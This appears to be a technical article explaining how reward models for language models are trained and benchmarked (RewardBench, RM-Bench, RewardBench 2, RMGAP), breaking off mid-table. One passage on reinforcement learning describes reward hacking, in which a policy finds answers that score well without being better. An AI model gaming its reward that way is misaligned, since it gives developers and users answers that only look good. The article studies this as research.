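# Evaluating reward models when answers are judged by many criteria

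## What a reward model does and how it is tested

A reward model is a program that scores or ranks a language model's answers to a prompt, standing in for a human or other judge. Developers use the scores to train the language model, called the *policy* in this role, and to pick the best of several answers it has produced. They need a stand-in because training requires judging far more answers than people could read, and because much of what people want from an answer is hard to put into a formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origin to this second difficulty, because people who cannot write down what makes an answer good can still pick the better of two.

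Errors in a reward model pass into the policy, so developers test the reward model before they rely on it. The usual test counts how often its scores agree with recorded choices between answers. This is nearly sufficient for questions with one right answer. But readers judge most answers by several standards at once, such as whether the answer is true, safe, in the requested format, and suited to them. A recorded choice doesn't show which of these standards decided it.

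### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records that a judge found one answer to a prompt better than another, without giving a reason. The best-known early collection comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy. Machines now supply many labels too. One of the collections used to train reward models in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) consists of 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

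A scalar reward model turns such labels into one number per answer. Engineers usually start from a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number once the model has read the prompt and the whole answer. To connect these numbers with the labels they borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

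$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The score of an answer is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the reward model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

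$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset $D$ of labelled pairs. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, so the formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

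The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the amount added could differ for every prompt. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. OpenAI had to set a zero point itself, and it shifted the scores so that its contractors' example answers averaged 0.

The formula also rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists and describes as often violated in practice. It assumes that one score per answer can account for every preference, and that it doesn't matter who did the judging. It also assumes that preferences are transitive. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

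### Kinds of reward model

Scalar models remain the standard type, and their weakness is easy to see. The number comes without a reason.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgment, usually with reasons. A program then extracts a choice or score from the text. Many of these models are ordinary chatbots with a suitable prompt. Lambert reprints one early judge's prompt, which includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a shorter variant that asks the model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

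Implicit reward models are a by-product of a training method called DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trained policy nevertheless contains a score for every answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

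In this expression $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. An answer scores high if training made it more probable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups implicit and ordinary scalar models together as "discriminative" because both return a number rather than text.

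Rubric-conditioned reward models judge an answer on each criterion in a written list, the rubric, and an aggregation rule combines the judgments into one score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic form as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$, where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ the score on it and $w_k$ its weight. This type overlaps with the generative one, because the judge that applies the rubric is often a language model. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge also writes the rubric. It lists criteria for the given prompt, picks a winner or declares a tie on each, and then states an overall preference.

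### What the scores are for

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user sees the answer with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r_j$. The policy's weights don't change. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt to test reward models this way. A larger $N$ takes more computing time and makes the sample more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

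Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers of that sort become more or less probable. Repeated over thousands of batches, this can go wrong in a familiar way: the policy finds answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the InstructGPT work the quantity to maximise was, in essence,

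$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $\pi_{\text{start}}$ for the policy before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. (Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart.)

InstructGPT was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A raw score of 4 is only informative relative to the score expected, so PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in the answer. The *advantage* is the actual result minus this prediction. PPO makes words with a positive advantage more probable and words with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits the size of each change. With a limit of 20%, for instance, PPO stops using a batch to raise a word's probability once the word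 is more than 20% likelier than when the policy wrote the answer.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, replaced the value function with something cheaper. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

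$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two get an advantage of −1 and the last two get +1. The policy then moves towards the last two. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how much the policy can change, and it needs less memory because it has no value function.

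### How the tests count

The standard test item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores both answers without access to the label, and it wins the item if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Over $M$ items, pairwise accuracy is the share of wins:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{c}) > r(x_i,y_i^{r})\,\big]$$

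The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which is based on this count. Assigning scores at random gives 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy sets the chosen answer against several rejected ones, and the reward model wins only if the chosen answer beats them all:

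$$\text{Acc}_{N} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x_i,y_i^{c}) > \max_{1\le j\le N-1} r(x_i,y_{i,j}^{r})\,\Big]$$

With random scores, each of the $N$ answers is equally likely to rank first, so the baseline accuracy is $1/N$. Most of RewardBench 2 uses four answers per prompt, which gives a baseline of 25%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore well above chance in the four-way test but close to the 50% baseline in the pairwise test. Generative models can either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer alone. Malik and colleagues tried both and reported whichever worked better.

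Both formulas depend only on the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) defends this, arguing that a reward model need only rank answers as the true reward would. This is clearly right for best-of-N selection, which uses only the top-ranked answer. But GRPO compares each score with the group's mean, so the gaps between scores matter too. Suppose one reward model scores four answers 0, 1, 2 and 10, and another scores them 0, 8, 9 and 10. Both models rank the answers identically and have the same accuracy, but the two middle answers fall below the mean under the first model and above it under the second, so GRPO would train the policy away from them in the first case and towards them in the second.

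### One answer, several standards

A user who has told an assistant that she dislikes medical jargon might write, "I have 500 mg paracetamol tablets and a bad back. How many can I take in a day? Exactly three bullet points, please." A good answer must meet at least four criteria, and no single method can check them all.

| Criterion | What a good answer does | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fact | Gives the usual adult limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | Compare with a reference, such as the official leaflet |
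| Required format | Has exactly three bullet points | Run a verifier, here a few lines of code that count them |
| Safe tone | Warns about overdose calmly and does not play down the danger | Have a person or a generative reward model apply a written safety rule |
| Fit to the user | Uses everyday words and counts in tablets | Ask her, or give a judge her stated wishes |

Researchers call such criteria heterogeneous because they differ in kind and in how they are checked. The bullet count is either right or wrong, and every competent programmer will get the same result. Tone is a matter of degree, and reasonable judges differ over it. Fit can't be judged until someone specifies the user, because a pharmacist asking the same question might want milligrams and the name of the liver enzyme. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools for such checks into rubrics, references,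 checklists, verifiers and the rules that weigh their results against each other. RewardBench 2 needed a similar mixture to decide which of its test answers were right. It used code to check precise instructions, and a vote among sampled answers, followed by a manual check, for mathematics. For factual accuracy, it used two language models that had to agree, and for safety, rubrics with human annotation.

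Now suppose one answer gives the right limit in four bullet points, and another uses three bullet points but wrongly gives a limit of twelve tablets. Most people would choose the first, and the label would record that choice but nothing about dose or format. The InstructGPT contractors did record some of this detail by ticking boxes for invented facts and for constraints the answer had met, but the reward model's loss used only their rankings. OpenAI also put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluations, so the same two answers could receive opposite labels.

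Researchers disagree about how tests of reward models should handle this variety. Some measure agreement with labelled choices, preferably on pairs where one answer is better for a reason that can be checked. Others vary the user and test whether the model's ranking changes to match, since two people can reasonably want different answers to the same prompt. A third group wants the model to judge each criterion separately, and tests those judgments as well as the final choice.

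## The case for measuring agreement with labelled choices

Testing a reward model against labelled choices is quick. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and half an hour on one with 70 billion. Training a policy with the same reward model and then testing the policy takes far longer, and the result also depends on the training settings. A developer with forty small reward models can test all of them on the benchmark in a working day, then train policies with only the best few.

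The results are also easy to reuse. Every reward model is tested on the same prompts, answers and labels, so scores from different papers can be compared. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took older reward models' scores from a paper of the previous year where available and ran only the missing tests. When a score looks wrong, outsiders can find out why. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an investigation that found a reward model whose text-processing software cut off the last few symbols of the input, which mark where the model should output its score.

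The view is persuasive, though, because a label can rest on a reason someone can check. Before 2024, developers tended to test reward models on held-out parts of their training labels. Lambert and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed so often on these labels that accuracy levelled off between 60 and 70%, which makes a score of 65% very hard to interpret. They looked instead for pairs in which one answer has a definite fault, such as a bug or a false statement. A good reward model should choose correctly on every such pair, and a wrong choice is an error rather than a difference of opinion.

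Supporters of this view can accept that the existing test items may not be good enough. They claim that people can replace bad items with harder, cleaner and more varied ones and keep the same simple count of agreements. The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 test that claim, because each was designed to fix something in an earlier one.

### From RewardBench to JudgeBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing datasets. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers against weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) consists largely of trick items, where the rejected answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different question. In Safety (740), the right choice is to refuse dangerous requests, but also to answer harmless ones that merely contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy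 code, and correct solutions in mathematics with faulty ones. A fifth section, Prior Sets, holds the older test sets. It counts half in the final score because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined:

$$\text{RewardBench} = \frac{\text{Chat}+\text{Chat Hard}+\text{Safety}+\text{Reasoning}+0.5\times\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

The top model in the original paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections, for an overall score of 89.0. By October 2024 a reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia project, had reached 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 models, which left little room for higher scores.

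Some of the items were easy because of the lengths of the answers. The leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face, which hosts it, list these lengths for every subset. In one of the easy Chat subsets, chosen answers average 2,283 characters and rejected ones 646, so a program that always picked the longer answer would do very well. It would fail on one of the trick subsets, where the chosen answers are shorter (735 characters against 1,623), and would do about as well as chance on the code items, where the lengths are almost equal. Still, a high Chat score could reflect little more than a preference for long answers.

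In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced this weakness to how earlier builders obtained their pairs. Often a strong language model had written the chosen answer and a weak one the rejected answer, so a reward model could pick the chosen answer by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers, except for harmful ones, which needed a model without safeguards. For chat, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a good answer, and human annotators confirmed the error. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled many answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong.

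Their opening example concerns Schrödinger's cat. The wrong answer is identical to the right one except that it has "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a third answer with the same error and an extra clause.

To measure this pull of style, GPT-4o produced each answer in three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each of the 1,327 prompts therefore has three right and three wrong answers, which make nine comparisons. The accuracies of one reward model, FsfairX, on the chat items show why this matters:

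| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| **Right answer long** | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| **Right answer long and formatted** | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer also has the more impressive style. Normal accuracy is the average of the cells on the diagonal, and hard accuracy is the average of those above it. FsfairX scored 93.3%, 72.1% and 18.6% on these three measures. When the right answer was short and the wrong one was long and formatted, it chose correctly about one time in fifty. Across all four domains, the best of nearly 40 reward models averaged 70.1%, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues were still running RM-Bench alongside RewardBench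 in November 2026, on the grounds that RewardBench rarely exposes either weakness.

RMB, another 2024 benchmark, addressed RewardBench's narrow range. It covers 49 helpfulness and harmlessness scenarios, using prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot, and includes best-of-N items. This breadth comes with weaker labels, because a language model decided which answers were better. An RMB score therefore measures agreement with that model.

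Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, which Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, introduced, keeps human taste and correctness apart. One part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, and mechanical checks mark every one of those 81,760 answers right or wrong. (Its builders also compared their measures with the results of a training experiment.)

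A benchmark that labels both crowd preference and correctness can show similarities and differences between reward models that one kind of label would miss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for many reward models, including two large generative ones, DeepSeek-GRM-27B and J1-Llama-70B. These two agree with the crowd's votes about equally often, 65.3% and 66.3% of the time, but score 60.4% and 72.9% on correctness.

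Another way to make the choices harder is to draw the pairs of answers from difficult examinations. JudgeBench does this for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so a judge often has to solve the problem to see which answer is right. GPT-4o scored 59.8% on it, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting.

### RewardBench 2

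By 2025, RewardBench had several faults that its builders wanted to fix. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions, said the aim of RewardBench 2 was to improve "both the breadth and depth of evaluation". About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. This matters because some benchmarks, such as the verifiable part of PPE, take their prompts from public tests that developers also use to measure their policies. Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 prompts with twenty such tests and found no overlap.

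The answers come from 20 language models, with some written by people. The wide pool guards against a bias that the team found along the way: a reward model leans slightly towards answers from the language model it grew out of. Starting from about 3,000 prompts, the team kept 1,865. (The programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the 2026 version under the title *RewardEval*.)

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, but what makes an answer right varies by domain. The last column gives the scores of the paper's best reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

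| Domain | Prompts | How the builders decided what is right | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A verifier function tested the constraint | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Sampled answers voted, then people checked every item | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics, then people checked every item | 96.7 |
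| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote lists of right and wrong answers with AI help | 81.2 |

In the Factuality domain, some wrong answers contain errors that the builders asked a language model to insert, and others contain errors that arose naturally. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then picked the most accurate of the four answers to each item, and the builders discarded the roughly 30% of items where its pick differed from the one GPT-4o had labelled accurate. Natural errors were harder for reward models to spot than inserted ones, which counts against the chat items of RM-Bench, where all the errors are inserted. Apart from spot checks, Factuality's answer key also relies on the judgments of the two language models, so a reward model more accurate than both may be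 marked wrong when it is right.

For the precise instructions, the builders added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to users' questions. A short program can check whether an answer meets the constraint, so these labels are very reliable. No such program works reliably for mathematics, because an exact match would reject correct answers that are rounded, use different units or are long. The builders therefore took the most common solution among five samples from each of several strong models, used a small language model to compare every answer with it, and then checked all the items by hand.

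Safety is more contested. The rubrics came from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a language model should decline a request, and they allow for partial refusals. The builders dropped categories that developers still disagree about, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Focus needs no judge, because its wrong answers are produced so that they miss the question. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers deal with the environmental effects, postwar diplomacy or American public opinion. The builders checked this method, but not every item it produced.

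The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a score of 80% may combine results on labels based on a program's output, two chatbots' agreement and a safety policy. The choice to weight domains equally makes one Ties prompt count almost five times as much as one Focus prompt, because Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495. The best model's average is 84.1, but it would be 88.7 if each domain were weighted by its number of prompts.

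An average can also hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4 and a reward model called INF-ORM both score 76.5, but Claude is 8.6 points better on Factuality and INF-ORM is 6.9 points better on Safety. A company that checks encyclopedia articles and a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers should use different criteria to choose between them. The domain scores show these differences, and they exposed a worse problem in *VERA* (2026), which describes a method for adapting language models that judge answers. The method lowered an 8-billion-parameter judge's Safety accuracy from 81.4% to 50.4% while raising its scores in the other five domains.

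Each item records a single verdict, however the builders decided on the right answer. That verdict is harder to settle for precise instructions, because an answer can meet the constraint and be poor otherwise, or be excellent and miss it. Malik and colleagues write that "it is not clear a priori which is more important". They took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model to hold general quality roughly constant, and removed constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These choices make the verdict clear, but they exclude items like the paracetamol question, where one answer has the right dose in four bullet points and another has the wrong dose in the requested three. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model detects a missed constraint when little else differs, but not how it weighs that constraint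 against other qualities.

A single verdict also does not show how the reward model reached it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnGRICH* that a generative model choosing between two answers can pick the right one even when its critique is wrong. With four answers, the model is less likely to be right by luck, but a correct choice still counts the same whether it came from sound reasoning or luck.

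### How the Ties score works

Many questions have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model that strongly prefers red to green has learned something useless. The items in the Ties domain therefore list several right and several wrong answers, and the score depends on how far apart the reward model puts them as well as on their order. Malik and colleagues define it in words, and a natural way to write it down uses two quantities:

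$$\text{gap} = \min_{\text{right}} r - \max_{\text{wrong}} r \qquad\qquad \text{spread} = \max_{\text{right}} r - \min_{\text{right}} r$$

The gap is the distance from the lowest-scored right answer down to the highest-scored wrong one, and the spread is the distance between the highest and lowest right answers. The first condition is that the gap is above zero, so that every right answer beats every wrong one. The second is that the gap is larger than the spread. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results. Suppose three reward models score five answers to the rainbow question:

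| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Spread | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Model A meets both conditions. Model B ranks all the right answers above all the wrong ones, so its ordinary accuracy would be perfect, but its scores for red and blue are further apart than its scores for blue and brown. Model C fails both conditions because it scores brown above blue.

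The difference between Models A and B would affect training. GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Model B's scores average 5, so red gets an advantage of about 1.5 and blue gets zero. Training would teach the policy to answer "red" but would not reinforce "blue". Model A's scores average 3, with every right answer above that average and both wrong answers below it.

Ties is the only domain in RewardBench 2 that measures more than the order of the scores, and it detects effects that the other domains miss. *BiArbiter* (2026) describes a judge with 4 billion parameters whose result on Ties fell from 87.2 to 78.8 when training sharpened the differences between its scores.

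### The scores in 2025 and 2026

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The best model of 2025 averaged 84.1 but had difficulty with precise instructions, scoring 66.3. Only six of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored above 50 in that domain, where guessing yields 25. This weakness is odd because a few lines of code can judge those items correctly every time.

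Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the winner, also trained an experimental version that scored 86.5, with 67.8 on precise instructions. That appears to be the highest published result for a named model under the official rules. A database at Stanford's AIMS lab, with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

The published comparisons are also out of date. *BiArbiter*, from November 2026, still uses Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to represent the strongest language models. It reports that its small judge beats that model on precise instructions by 44.4% to 41.9%, which is 71 right answers against 67 on the domain's 160 prompts. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four prompts, and both scores are more than 20 points below the best score of 2025.

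Scores are harder to compare across papers for generative reward models than for scalar ones, because evaluators have more to decide. A generative model's ratings from 1 to 10 are often tied, and Malik and colleagues give half a point when the right answer shares the top rating with one other. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts every such case as wrong, and leaves out the Ties subset because it is scored differently. *VERA* presents the four answers in four different orders and averages the results. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the right answer with each wrong one in both orders and counts a win only if the right answer beats them all.

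*VERA* also warns that its judges choose an answer without scoring it, so they produce no score gap or spread. Their Ties results, and any average that includes those results, are therefore not comparable with the official ones. Each of these choices is defensible, but a table that mixes them compares scoring methods as well as reward models. A shared protocol would fix this problem, but better labels would not.

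### When higher scores do not carry over

The most serious evidence against relying on a benchmark of this kind comes from the team that leads it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results elsewhere sometimes improved, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes got worse. A few rows from their results show the pattern:

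| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE correctness | PPE votes | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8B | 89.0 | 71.3 | 63.5 | 57.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 61.3 |
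| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

(B stands for billions of parameters.) From the first row to the second, RewardBench rises by four points while RM-Bench falls by almost seven. In the third and fourth rows, the small model scores ten points lower than LDL-Reward on RewardBench but averages higher on the other six benchmarks (68.6 against 67.0), with about a fortieth of the parameters. Someone choosing by RewardBench alone would pick the larger model, which is worse on these figures.

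Part of the explanation is that developers had come to build their models in similar ways. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. The leaderboard, now frozen, carries a warning that many of its top models were trained on contaminated data, meaning data that overlaps with the test.

Malik and colleagues answer this by comparing the benchmarks on 17 reward models of their own, which they had not tuned to do well on RewardBench. Across these models, scores on the old and new versions are almost perfectly correlated (0.97, where 1 is perfect). The correlation is weaker among other developers' models. They take the difference as a sign that developers had been targeting the old benchmark. If so, it measured something real until developers began targeting it, and the remedy is a new benchmark with unseen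 prompts, which they built.

The correlation of 0.97 overstates how closely the benchmarks agree, however. The 17 models include three that the team deliberately trained badly, using reversed labels, and two of those score 6 and 22 on RewardBench 2. Any sensible test would rank such models last, and that alone raises the correlation. Without the three, the correlations from the published scores are about 0.90 between the two versions of RewardBench, 0.78 between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and only 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the crowd votes in PPE. Fourteen models are too few for precise figures, but the benchmarks clearly agree much more about which reward models are bad than about which of the decent ones is best.

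Malik and colleagues don't claim much more than that. In their experiments, the benchmark predicted results well for best-of-N selection but only roughly for PPO training, and they call a good score necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring model and adapting it to one's own training, rather than simply downloading the model.

The critics' own results, in the last row of the table, provide a better reply. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept using labelled choices, training their models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs and focusing on the quality of the labels. Their earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a hard accuracy of 49.3% on RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, and the new one reached 86.5%. On precise instructions, the new model scored 66.3, against 54.4 for the better of two reward models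 that judge by rubrics.

In an earlier trial, adding another 12 million pairs with unchecked labels brought no improvement over the starting model. Annotators' labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had a written guideline for the item, a search engine and other tools. The score of 86.5 on RewardBench 2 came from adding back pairs that the team had first discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, so many of the public labels had evidently been reversed.

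The evidence mostly supports the claim that better data can fix the faults of labelled tests. RewardBench's bias towards style, narrow range and overused prompts could all be fixed, and the reward models that did best on the newer benchmarks were trained on better labels of the same simple kind. The annotators who produced the best of those labels followed guidelines listing what a good answer to each prompt needed, but the labels recorded only which answer won.

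Some of the clear verdicts also come from what the builders left out. Malik and colleagues avoided using human votes as the answer key because that would make some people's tastes the target for everyone, and they dropped the safety categories on which reasonable developers differ. This makes the test a fairer measure of whether a reward model can recognise a mistake, but leaves it with no questions on which two users would rightly choose different answers.

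## The case for testing whether a reward model adapts to different users

Supporters of testing adaptation see a serious gap in benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which lack questions on which users would rightly disagree. A reward model could predict the average reader's taste perfectly and still rank answers badly for everyone whose taste is different, and this failure would not show in its score.

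This view is part of a wider argument for *pluralistic alignment*, the effort to make AI systems serve people who disagree with one another. A survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes goals that share this name. "Overton" pluralism means setting out the range of reasonable views in one answer. Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. Steerable pluralism means answering as a particular person or group would want. This last goal is the one behind the tests described here, since a test item can specify a user for whom the reward model must pick a suitable answer. The survey also recommends that anyone who claims success specify whose judgments define it.

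Supporters differ over how much a user's wishes should count. *Position* (2026) endorses the pluralists' criticism of averaging but puts non-negotiable minimum standards before anyone's preferences, and accepts that this rules out many things people want. On this view, a patient asking about paracetamol may choose the tone of the answer but not the dose it recommends.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how strongly users value accuracy, length, tables and other features of an answer, and how much those tastes vary. They then simulated a service that picks one of ten models' answers to each prompt. Their statistical model predicted that picking by the prompt alone would beat always using the best single model 54% of the time, and that picking by both the prompt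 and the user's tastes would beat it 65% of the time. The estimates also give some support to the case against such testing, because accuracy was the most valued feature, although users differed widely in how much weight they gave it.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks chatbots separately for each of 115 active Arena users. For most users, the ranking bears little relation to the overall one. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because each user's votes cover few of the possible pairs of chatbots.

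### RMGAP: a different prompt for every answer

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test in which the right answer changes while the candidate answers stay the same. They began with 5,551 prompts from public collections, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. They then removed duplicates, non-English text and prompts that already assigned the model a role, which left 3,371.

For each prompt, a language model writes four answers in different styles. A style sets one of five levels on each of five dimensions: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. This makes 3,125 possible styles. Any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total, out of a possible 20, so the answers are easy to tell apart.

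A language model then reads all four answers and writes a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that answer is the best choice. In one item, the four answers explain what armed robbery is. A terse, highly formal answer gets a prompt from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents. A long, chatty answer gets a prompt from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

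Finally, a language model rewords each new prompt twice without changing the request. Each item therefore has four answers and twelve prompts. Two other language models review the items, and a third settles disagreements. Programs check the mathematics and code so that a wrong solution can't decide a comparison. Zhou and Li also inspected a fifth of the items by hand. The final set has 1,097 items.

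Each answer is right for one of the four situations and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always preferred long or formal answers would judge exactly half the pairs correctly and pick the best of four answers exactly a quarter of the time. The style bias that RM-Bench measures therefore cancels out.

Zhou and Li tested 24 set-ups, some of which use the same language model with different scoring methods. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranks all four answers the same way for all three wordings of a prompt. The last two rows of the table follow from the design and give the figures expected without any adaptation.

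| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
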